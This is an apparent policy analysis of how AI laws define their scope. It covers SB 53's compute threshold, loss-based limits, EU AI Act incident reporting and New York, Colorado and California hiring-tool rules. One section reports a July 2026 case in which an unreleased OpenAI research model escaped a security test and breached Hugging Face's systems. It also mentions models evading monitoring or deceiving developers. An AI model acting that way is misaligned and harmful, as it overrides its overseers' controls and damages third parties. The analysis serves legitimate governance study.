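| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | All frontier developers | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | New or substantially modified frontier models |
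| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Frontier models in internal use |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | Frontier models; reporting on other foundation models is voluntary |
| Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers | Large frontier developers | The duty applies to the company as a whole |

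The basic transparency report contains little about safety. It lists the developer's website and contact method, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer must also include its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

If Anthropic has trained any frontier model, it must still have a framework and a channel for employees. But for a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations, it need not apply the framework, publish a report or tell the state about an incident that involves only that model. Developers often publish such reports voluntarily, and Anthropic may do all of this anyway, so the threshold mainly limits what the state can require.

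SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it lets each large developer decide how to assess such risks. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Errors in scope would have more serious effects if California adopted the recommendations that Newsom announced on 18 November 2026. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include mandatory standards and independent testing throughout a model's training and use. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. The announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies", so the recommendations may cover more than SB 53 does. But if legislators kept SB 53's present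 definition, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations would be exempt from these measures as well as from SB 53's reporting requirements.

### How long a lower line would last

The obvious fix is to lower the compute threshold, perhaps to 10^25 operations. The faster developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, the sooner the new threshold would go out of date.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute developers needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so researchers rarely have scores from one test for both old and new models. The paper therefore gave each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, on the same scale. Its statistical model predicts a score from the gap between the two, and the predicted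 score is 50% when they are equal. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the software can estimate all the numbers together, which lets researchers compare models from different years even if they never took the same test.

At that rate, the ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years. It reaches 10^25 when 6^*t* = 10:

*t* = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

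An older estimate gives much more time. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition network had halved every 16 months. A tenfold reduction takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 halvings, or about 53 months at this pace. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is the better guide because it is recent and covers the general abilities these laws are concerned with. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, as McCandlish said they did for Claude, the real gains in efficiency were probably larger than that estimate suggests.

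California's timetable takes up most of the 15 months. If the Department of Technology recommended a threshold of 10^25 on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agreed that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen sixfold, so the new threshold would exempt models as capable as those that a threshold of 6 × 10^25 would have exempted a year earlier. About three months later, it would exempt models as capable as those that the 10^26 threshold exempted when the department wrote its report.

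The same arithmetic applies to the executive order. About 37 months passed between October 2023 and early December 2026. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, the ability that 10^26 operations could have bought at the start would need only about 4 × 10^23 at the end. If it halved every 16 months, that ability would need about 2 × 10^25. The two rates give very different answers, but under either of them the unchanged threshold would correspond to a much more capable model by the end of the period.

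### Forecasts of too many models

Larger training budgets are raising the number of models above the threshold, even as better algorithms allow some capable models to stay below it. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and objects that legislators meant to cover only a handful of systems.

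Epoch AI warns that its projections are likely to be too low once a threshold is far below the compute used to train the best models, because its data leave out many less notable models. Anthropic's disclosure suggests an error in the other direction, because such forecasts start from estimates of the compute used in past training runs. If those estimates are too high for other companies as well as for Anthropic, fewer models will exceed the threshold than forecast. So there is currently better evidence that the 10^26 threshold misses frontier models than that it will cover hundreds of ordinary ones.

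A single compute threshold can miss frontier models and still cover weaker ones because developers differ in efficiency. One company may reach the frontier with 8 × 10^25 operations while another spends 2 × 10^26 on a model that is a year behind. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the second model would leave out even more frontier models, and lowering it enough to include the first would also cover many models that raise little concern.

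Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall also depends on whether the law is meant to cover the few best models or a fixed danger. For a danger such as expert help with making a biological weapon, the threshold needs to fall as models reach that ability with less training compute. SB 53 combines the two aims. It defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, a standard that doesn't change as models improve, but it instructs the Department of Technology to reserve the term "frontier model" for models at the frontier of AI development.

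California's revenue threshold reduces the burden of covering too many models. A small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. The Center for Data Innovation describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reports. Under SB 53, a small company would face only a small part of that burden, especially since legislators dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits.

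### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic had supported SB 53, and McCandlish said the company regarded the 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, so the lower threshold would cover more of its models, but he can't be sure because he doesn't know their figures.

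David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the change. In October 2026 he wrote that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 he associates with leading models, so the cost of complying would fall on smaller developers and could help the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

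Sacks is right that many more companies can afford a training run of 10^25 operations than one of 10^26. At the chip prices assumed above, a 10^25 run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can pay. His word "eventually" is also fair, because the cost will fall over time.

But Sacks's comparison with 10^27 looks weaker since Anthropic's disclosure four days later. Some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 is less than ten times below them. Whether a startup would have to comply depends on the rest of the bill as well as the compute threshold. With a revenue condition like California's, a company could train at 10^25 and still avoid the heaviest duties until it earned more than $500 million a year. A bill without such a condition would deserve Sacks's criticism.

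The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop it and update it regularly. This would deal with the cause of the problem, but the federal body would have to choose tests and decide what score makes a model dangerous, and developers would learn only after training whether the definition covered them.

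### Pretraining loss as an alternative

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure that takes some account of better algorithms. Laboratories would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He meant the limits to be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure in a law's scope clause.

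Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and each token takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode. At one in seven, each token takes about 2.8 bits. This is why Kaplan describes loss as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text.

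Loss has a clear advantage over compute for defining frontier models, because a loss limit still covers a model after engineers find a way to train it with fewer operations. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but set out three drawbacks, one of which is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives his figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an Anthropic index that combines many capability tests. The gap was larger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

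A limit on loss could even stop a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index against o3's 149, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped only GPT-4.5.

These comparisons are rough, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts and the tests behind the index did not all use the same settings. The three Sonnet models show the same pattern, and the difference in texts is largely not a problem for them because they come from one company. A law would need to measure loss on a common text that developers hadn't used in training.

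Loss can also fall without a matching rise in capability. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation organization METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while improvement on measures of capability had not sped up as much. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

Kaplan next objects that a developer can cheat by adjusting its training so that the reported loss gets worse while the model stays just as useful. The developer would sacrifice almost nothing by doing this. Compute is harder to disguise, because a developer that uses fewer operations has to give something up or find a better method.

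Kaplan's last objection is that if only pretraining counted, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks for reward, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技. SB 53 has less of this problem because its compute total includes reinforcement learning.

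Kaplan would keep loss but also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These three measures are closer to what legislators worry about than loss or a count of operations. Independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal work would take part in the tracking.

A definition based on whether a finished model can evade monitoring would fit poorly with the instructions that California gave its Department of Technology. Under section 22757.14, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. A monitoring-evasion test does badly on the first two criteria, and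 on the third unless evaluators get the access that Kaplan proposes. A compute threshold does fairly well on all three, so the department has good statutory reasons to recommend another one in its first report.

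## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the laws that might have covered it

In July 2026, during an internal security test, AI models at OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the breach. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences.

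Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Booth wrote that no law had required OpenAI to disclose this, and discussed the state laws of California and New York. In October, two writers on the legal site Lawfare concluded that EU law had required OpenAI to report the incident to regulators. Both conclusions can be right, because the American and European laws use different words for the model, its release and the harm.

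### Whether the model was a frontier model

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which must involve a frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI is very probably a frontier developer, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI. But OpenAI could have trained this research model with fewer operations.

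SB 53 may not cover a model that is still being trained. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, but the law defines a frontier model as one that was trained using more than 10^26 operations. If a developer planned a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and the model broke into another company's systems after 8 × 10^25, SB 53 would already apply to the developer, but arguably not yet to the model.

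In December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic used the incident to argue against the compute threshold. According to IT之家's Chinese summary, he said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations alone had left the incident outside regulation. If so, OpenAI must have trained the model with no more than that. But McCandlish doesn't know other developers' figures, so he was presumably relying on another source, perhaps California's November review of its law. No figure for the research model appears to be public.

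Even if McCandlish is right about the model, the threshold is only part of the explanation. SB 53 required OpenAI to report only if the model was a frontier model and the event was a critical safety incident. If California had used the threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic now recommends, the event would still have had to be a critical safety incident.

### The harm that SB 53 requires

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

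- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

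The loss-of-control category fits the July incident well, except that no injuries have been reported. The catastrophic-risk category also fits in part, because it includes AI autonomously carrying out serious cyberattacks or evading human control, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the harm to Hugging Face was far below that.

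The best argument for a duty to report relies on the deception category, because it requires no injury. That category has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but the exception probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit vulnerable software, not whether they would deceive it. It is less clear that the models deceived anyone, since a model can break out of a test environment and defeat its developer's controls without misleading the developer.

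California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident because it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). They could have meant that the model, the harm or both fell short, but the lack of any injury explains much of the decision.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that legislators had set the bar so high that companies would report "only the most grievous incidents". The bar is a little lower than that suggests, since one injury after a loss of control is enough to require a report. Arnold's criticism is still fair, because an AI agent can badly damage computer systems without physically hurting anyone.

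A high bar for reporting does save officials from reading about every minor escape. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before. But the Governor of California counted only dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped such environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and a state office could easily read that many reports.

### Two earlier drafts with a lower bar

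Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's models attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, so the event would probably have met this definition.

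But SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and initially also required that training cost more than $100 million. If the research model was below the compute threshold, as McCandlish's statement implies, SB 1047 would not have covered the incident either. Wiener's complaint is therefore convincing on the definition of harm but not on the definition of the model.

New York's legislature passed similar wording on incidents in its original RAISE Act. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said that this version would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. His argument about the harm is good, but the original Act also had a compute threshold. The final Act was not due to take effect until January 2027, so it could not have applied in July whatever its wording.

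A required report might not have reached the public. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, incident reports sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the public records law. Other developers learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than they would have from a confidential report to that office.

### "Placed on the market" and the research exemption

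SB 53's definition of an incident does not require the developer to have released the model, but release matters much more under the EU AI Act.

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, shows how the phrase "placed on the market" limits the Act more than once. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the definition of a provider also refers to placing a model on the market. On a literal reading, a developer testing a model it has never offered to anyone is not the provider of a general-purpose model, so the developer has no duty to report what the model does.

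Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI meant to keep its test isolated, so a regulator would have only a weak argument that it became real-world testing once the models reached another company.

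Several commentators have doubted that OpenAI had to report the incident. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) questions whether Europe's reporting rules cover the model that did most of the work. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) raises the same doubt about the report OpenAI sent to the EU.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), by contrast, conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable under the Act, but they share the concern that future incidents may not be. Under the Act, one break-in can be reportable and a similar one not, depending on the history of the models involved.

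OpenAI could owe a report if a model already available in Europe took part, even if an unreleased one did most of the damage. It could also owe one if it built the research model from the same large pre-training run as a product it already sold in Europe. The European Commission considers everything a provider develops from one such run to be a single model, so it could treat the two as one model that was already on the market.

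Neither argument would apply to a developer that trained an entirely new model and tested it alone. If that model broke into Hugging Face in the same way, it would do the same harm, but the developer could rely on the research exemption. Once the developer released the model, it would lose this defence for later incidents.

Internal use might also bring a model within the Act, as Andrš warns. Under a recital, the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to run its public chatbot could therefore have duties. This argument is harder to apply to safety tests. They may be essential to a future product, but so is most development, and if all of it counted, the research exemption would have almost no effect.

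The Act's text also weighs against reading the exemption too broadly. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. Companies may also have to notify the Commission about a model before its training begins. These provisions would make little sense if the Act did not apply to any model until its release. But a developer could reply that they concern models it intends to sell, and that it never planned to sell this one.

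### What counts as a serious incident in Europe

Even if the model was within the Act, the event had to be a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
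- serious harm to property or the environment

A model acting through tools on other computers is plausibly an AI system, so the July incident should meet that part of the definition. The first two kinds of harm don't fit the incident. Harm to property might, if a court accepted that it includes damage to a company's servers and data and that the damage was serious enough. The provision on fundamental rights could apply if the breach exposed Europeans' personal data in violation of data protection law. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined and that industry has criticised them.

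This definition is still easier to meet than California's, because it has no $1 billion minimum and includes legal harms that injure nobody. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, goes further by expressly providing for reports on serious cybersecurity breaches. The wording on harm was therefore the clearest obstacle to covering the incident under California's law, while in Europe the wording on release was probably a greater obstacle than the wording on harm.

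Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay". The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure whether the definition applies has good reason to report anyway. OpenAI's decision to report therefore does not prove that it had to.

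### The Commission's response

The duty to report already applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. From then on, the Commission could evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Later that month the Commission confirmed its first formal requests for information. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and focused on systemic risk. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office wanted detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during cybersecurity tests.

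On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) calls a recall the Act's most severe measure in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall would not help much against an unreleased research model, since the Commission cannot recall a product that nobody has received. The Commission could still put pressure on OpenAI through the models that the company sells.

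In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter the first test of enforcement. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. An investigation might force the Commission to say when a model under test is on the market. But the Commission could avoid the issue by asking only whether each company had properly managed the risks of its released models.

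### Proposals to change the wording

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and monitoring during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, warned that competitors might struggle to absorb the costs. His concern is fair, but it is about which companies the law should cover, and a small company's model can also break into other systems.

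OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later proposed that governments require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. Because this duty is based on control, it could apply before a model is released.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by the research organization GovAI, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. The EU does not require such investigations, even when a company reports an incident.

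The table compares how far each proposal would change the three kinds of wording.

| Proposal | The model | Its release | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 | Covers models trained with less compute | No change | No change |
| OpenAI's request to California | No change to the threshold | Adds monitoring during training and evaluation | Treats break-ins as potentially serious, but leaves the reporting definition unclear |
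| GovAI's recommendations | No new threshold | Covers training, evaluation and internal use | Adds near misses |
| California's November recommendations | Standards for all AI companies | Testing throughout training, development and use | Wider incident reporting, with the wording still to come |

If the research model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, California would have needed both Anthropic's change and GovAI's to cover the incident, one to include the model and the other to include an event without injuries. If the model was above that threshold, a broader definition of harm would have been enough.

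California has started working on a fix. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, cited AI agents that had worked "to defeat security protocols." The order led to the November recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then. The legislature will still have to decide how serious a harm short of injury must be before a developer has to report it.

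## Laws on automated decisions in New York City, Colorado and California

In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems". The term describes what software does, so it avoids the questions about training compute and release that complicate the laws on frontier models. But the task force couldn't agree on what the term covered. O'Shaughnessy recounts that at one hearing a city agency argued that the proposed definition was so broad that it might include spreadsheet formulas. The task force set out to address how the city used such systems, but by the end of its eighteen-month term it was only trying to define which ones needed oversight.

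The agency's objection was reasonable, but excluding every simple calculation would also have been a mistake. A housing office might use one spreadsheet formula to add up its heating bills and an equally simple one to rank families waiting for a flat, but the second affects who gets a home. A function-based definition therefore has to specify how much a tool must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Later laws have tried to do this with words such as "substantially" and "materially".

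New York City agencies now report their own algorithmic tools each year under a separate law, Local Law 35. A city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools.

### New York City's rule on hiring tools

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November of that year. The law covers private employers' use of software that applies AI, machine learning, statistical models or data analysis to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. It applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. The list of techniques is so broad that the law's scope depends mostly on how employers use the output.

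An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year and publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

In everyday English, a tool substantially assists a decision if it makes a real difference to it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, chose a narrower meaning. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the phrase applies only if an employer does one of the following:

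- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment

The department's September 2022 draft had also covered outputs used to "modify" such a conclusion. Even so, the employment lawyers Ray and Paretti (2022) told employers that the draft would "define and limit" the statutory phrase.

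The department meanwhile broadened the technical part of the definition. The draft had covered only tools that developers refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data, and the final rule dropped this condition. More kinds of software now qualify, but an employer can take any tool out of scope by giving it less weight in its decisions. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the public comments, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

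The rule also requires that a computer choose at least some of the inputs and their relative importance, so a scoring formula falls outside the law if managers set all the weights themselves. The EU's definition of an AI system has a similar effect on credit scores.

### An employer with a human reviewer

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job in Manhattan. Software scores each application out of 100, and a recruiter reads every application and gives her own score. The software's score counts for 40% of the total and the recruiter's for 60%, and the company invites everyone with a total of at least 75 to an interview. The recruiter can change who is invited.

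| Applicant | Software | Recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 69 |

The recruiter preferred B, but A gets the interview. The company still doesn't rely solely on the software and gives the recruiter's judgment more weight. B could argue that the software overruled the recruiter, but the company could reply that the recruiter had only given a score and was free to add B to the list. B would have had a much better argument under the draft, since the software at least modified the result. Under the final rule, the company probably doesn't have to get an audit or tell B about the software.

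If the company instead split the recruiter's 60% into two criteria, experience and the cover letter, at 30% each, the software's 40% would become the heaviest criterion. The company would then need an audit, although the software would have no more influence than before.

The law would still apply to the company if it added a human reviewer only at the end. If the software alone rejected 600 applicants before the recruiter saw the rest, the company would be relying solely on the software's output at that stage. In the department's example, a tool that only screens résumés early in the process needs an audit.

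The three situations are also a poor fit for employers that use several tools. Suppose a company has no recruiter and gives two AI scores a weight of 50% each. Under a literal reading of the rule, neither score is the only factor or the one with the most weight. The department would probably treat the pair as a single tool, since the law covers "any computational process", but the rule does not address this case.

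### What the compliance studies found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers about five months after enforcement began in July 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to candidates. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but an outsider can't tell which from these figures, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist its decisions. It might also have emailed its notices to candidates or put an audit where the students didn't find it. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because one gives the software's scores more weight, and a job applicant normally can't find out how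 much weight an employer gives them.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them. This overstates their legal discretion, because the department could disagree with an employer's reading and seek a penalty, but it is closer to the truth in practice. Wright and colleagues explain that enforcement relies on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of.

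The published audits may also be a biased sample. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the audits in the earlier study contained 386 ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8.

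The tools may have been fair, or their developers may have adjusted them to meet the well-known 0.8 standard. Employers may also have withheld bad results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. This is plausible because, at up to $1,500 a day, a single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $547,500, and Wright and colleagues note that discrimination cases can cost much more.

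Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every published audit and by November 2024 had found 116 in 44 reports. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap exaggerates possible non-compliance, because some of this software doesn't score people and some large companies don't hire in New York. The researchers also found that missing demographic data could hide ratios below 0.8.

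The New York State Comptroller then examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. Staff at the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

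This is good evidence of weak enforcement, but it reveals little about whether the definition is too narrow, because an employer that published an audit had already accepted that the law applied to it. If the department only checks published audits more strictly, other employers may have another reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Its promise to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, where appropriate, is more useful, because an inspector could then see how much an employer really relies on a score. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has also become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, with more money and staff.

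### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. A substantial factor was something an AI system generated that assisted in making the decision and could alter its outcome. The software in the Manhattan example would have met this test, because a different score could have changed who got an interview. (This definition and the California rules below are given as commonly reported and are worth checking against the official texts.)

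Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

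The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. MultiState's *What Is AI?* explains that other legislators have made the same choice in order to target specific harms. The bill defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and uses computation to produce information for a decision about an individual. Most duties apply only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people.

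The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" could make a violation harder to prove. A rejected applicant may be able to show that a score could have mattered but not that it did. The act's examples reduce this difficulty because they include scoring and ranking as ways of affecting an outcome. In the Manhattan example, the software's 40% share would almost certainly be enough.

Unlike New York's rule, the Colorado act doesn't exempt employers who give a recruiter more say than the software. It instead makes human review a remedy for the applicant. If the company rejected B in Colorado, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software had played. B could then ask for "meaningful human review", which the company would have to provide as far as commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and not simply default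 to the software's output.

The act addresses the old dispute over spreadsheets by excluding those that "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. This adds an exclusion based partly on technique to a definition based on function. The exclusion makes sense for heating bills, but it could also cover the housing office's formula for ranking families if an employee had to analyse the results.

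### California's draft and final rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology before finishing its rules. Its 2024 draft covered technology that made decisions, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, meaning that a person used the output as a key factor in a decision. The final text, which the state approved in September 2025, covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until January 2027 to comply.

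The agency defined "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. An employer can't avoid this definition by having an employee approve every result unread. For the review to count as human involvement, the employee must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

California's draft would probably have covered the Manhattan company, since a score worth 40% is arguably a key factor. The final rules probably would not cover it if the recruiter actually reviewed the software's scores and could change the list. This condition is better than New York's because it concerns what the reviewer does rather than the weight the employer assigns. But a conscientious reviewer can still trust a biased score too much, and the applicant would have no right to notice under these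 rules.

California's separate rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, cover even systems that merely facilitate human decisions about jobs. The same software can therefore fall under one set of state rules but not another. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex situation for employers that screen applicants with AI.

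### Language models and agents in hiring

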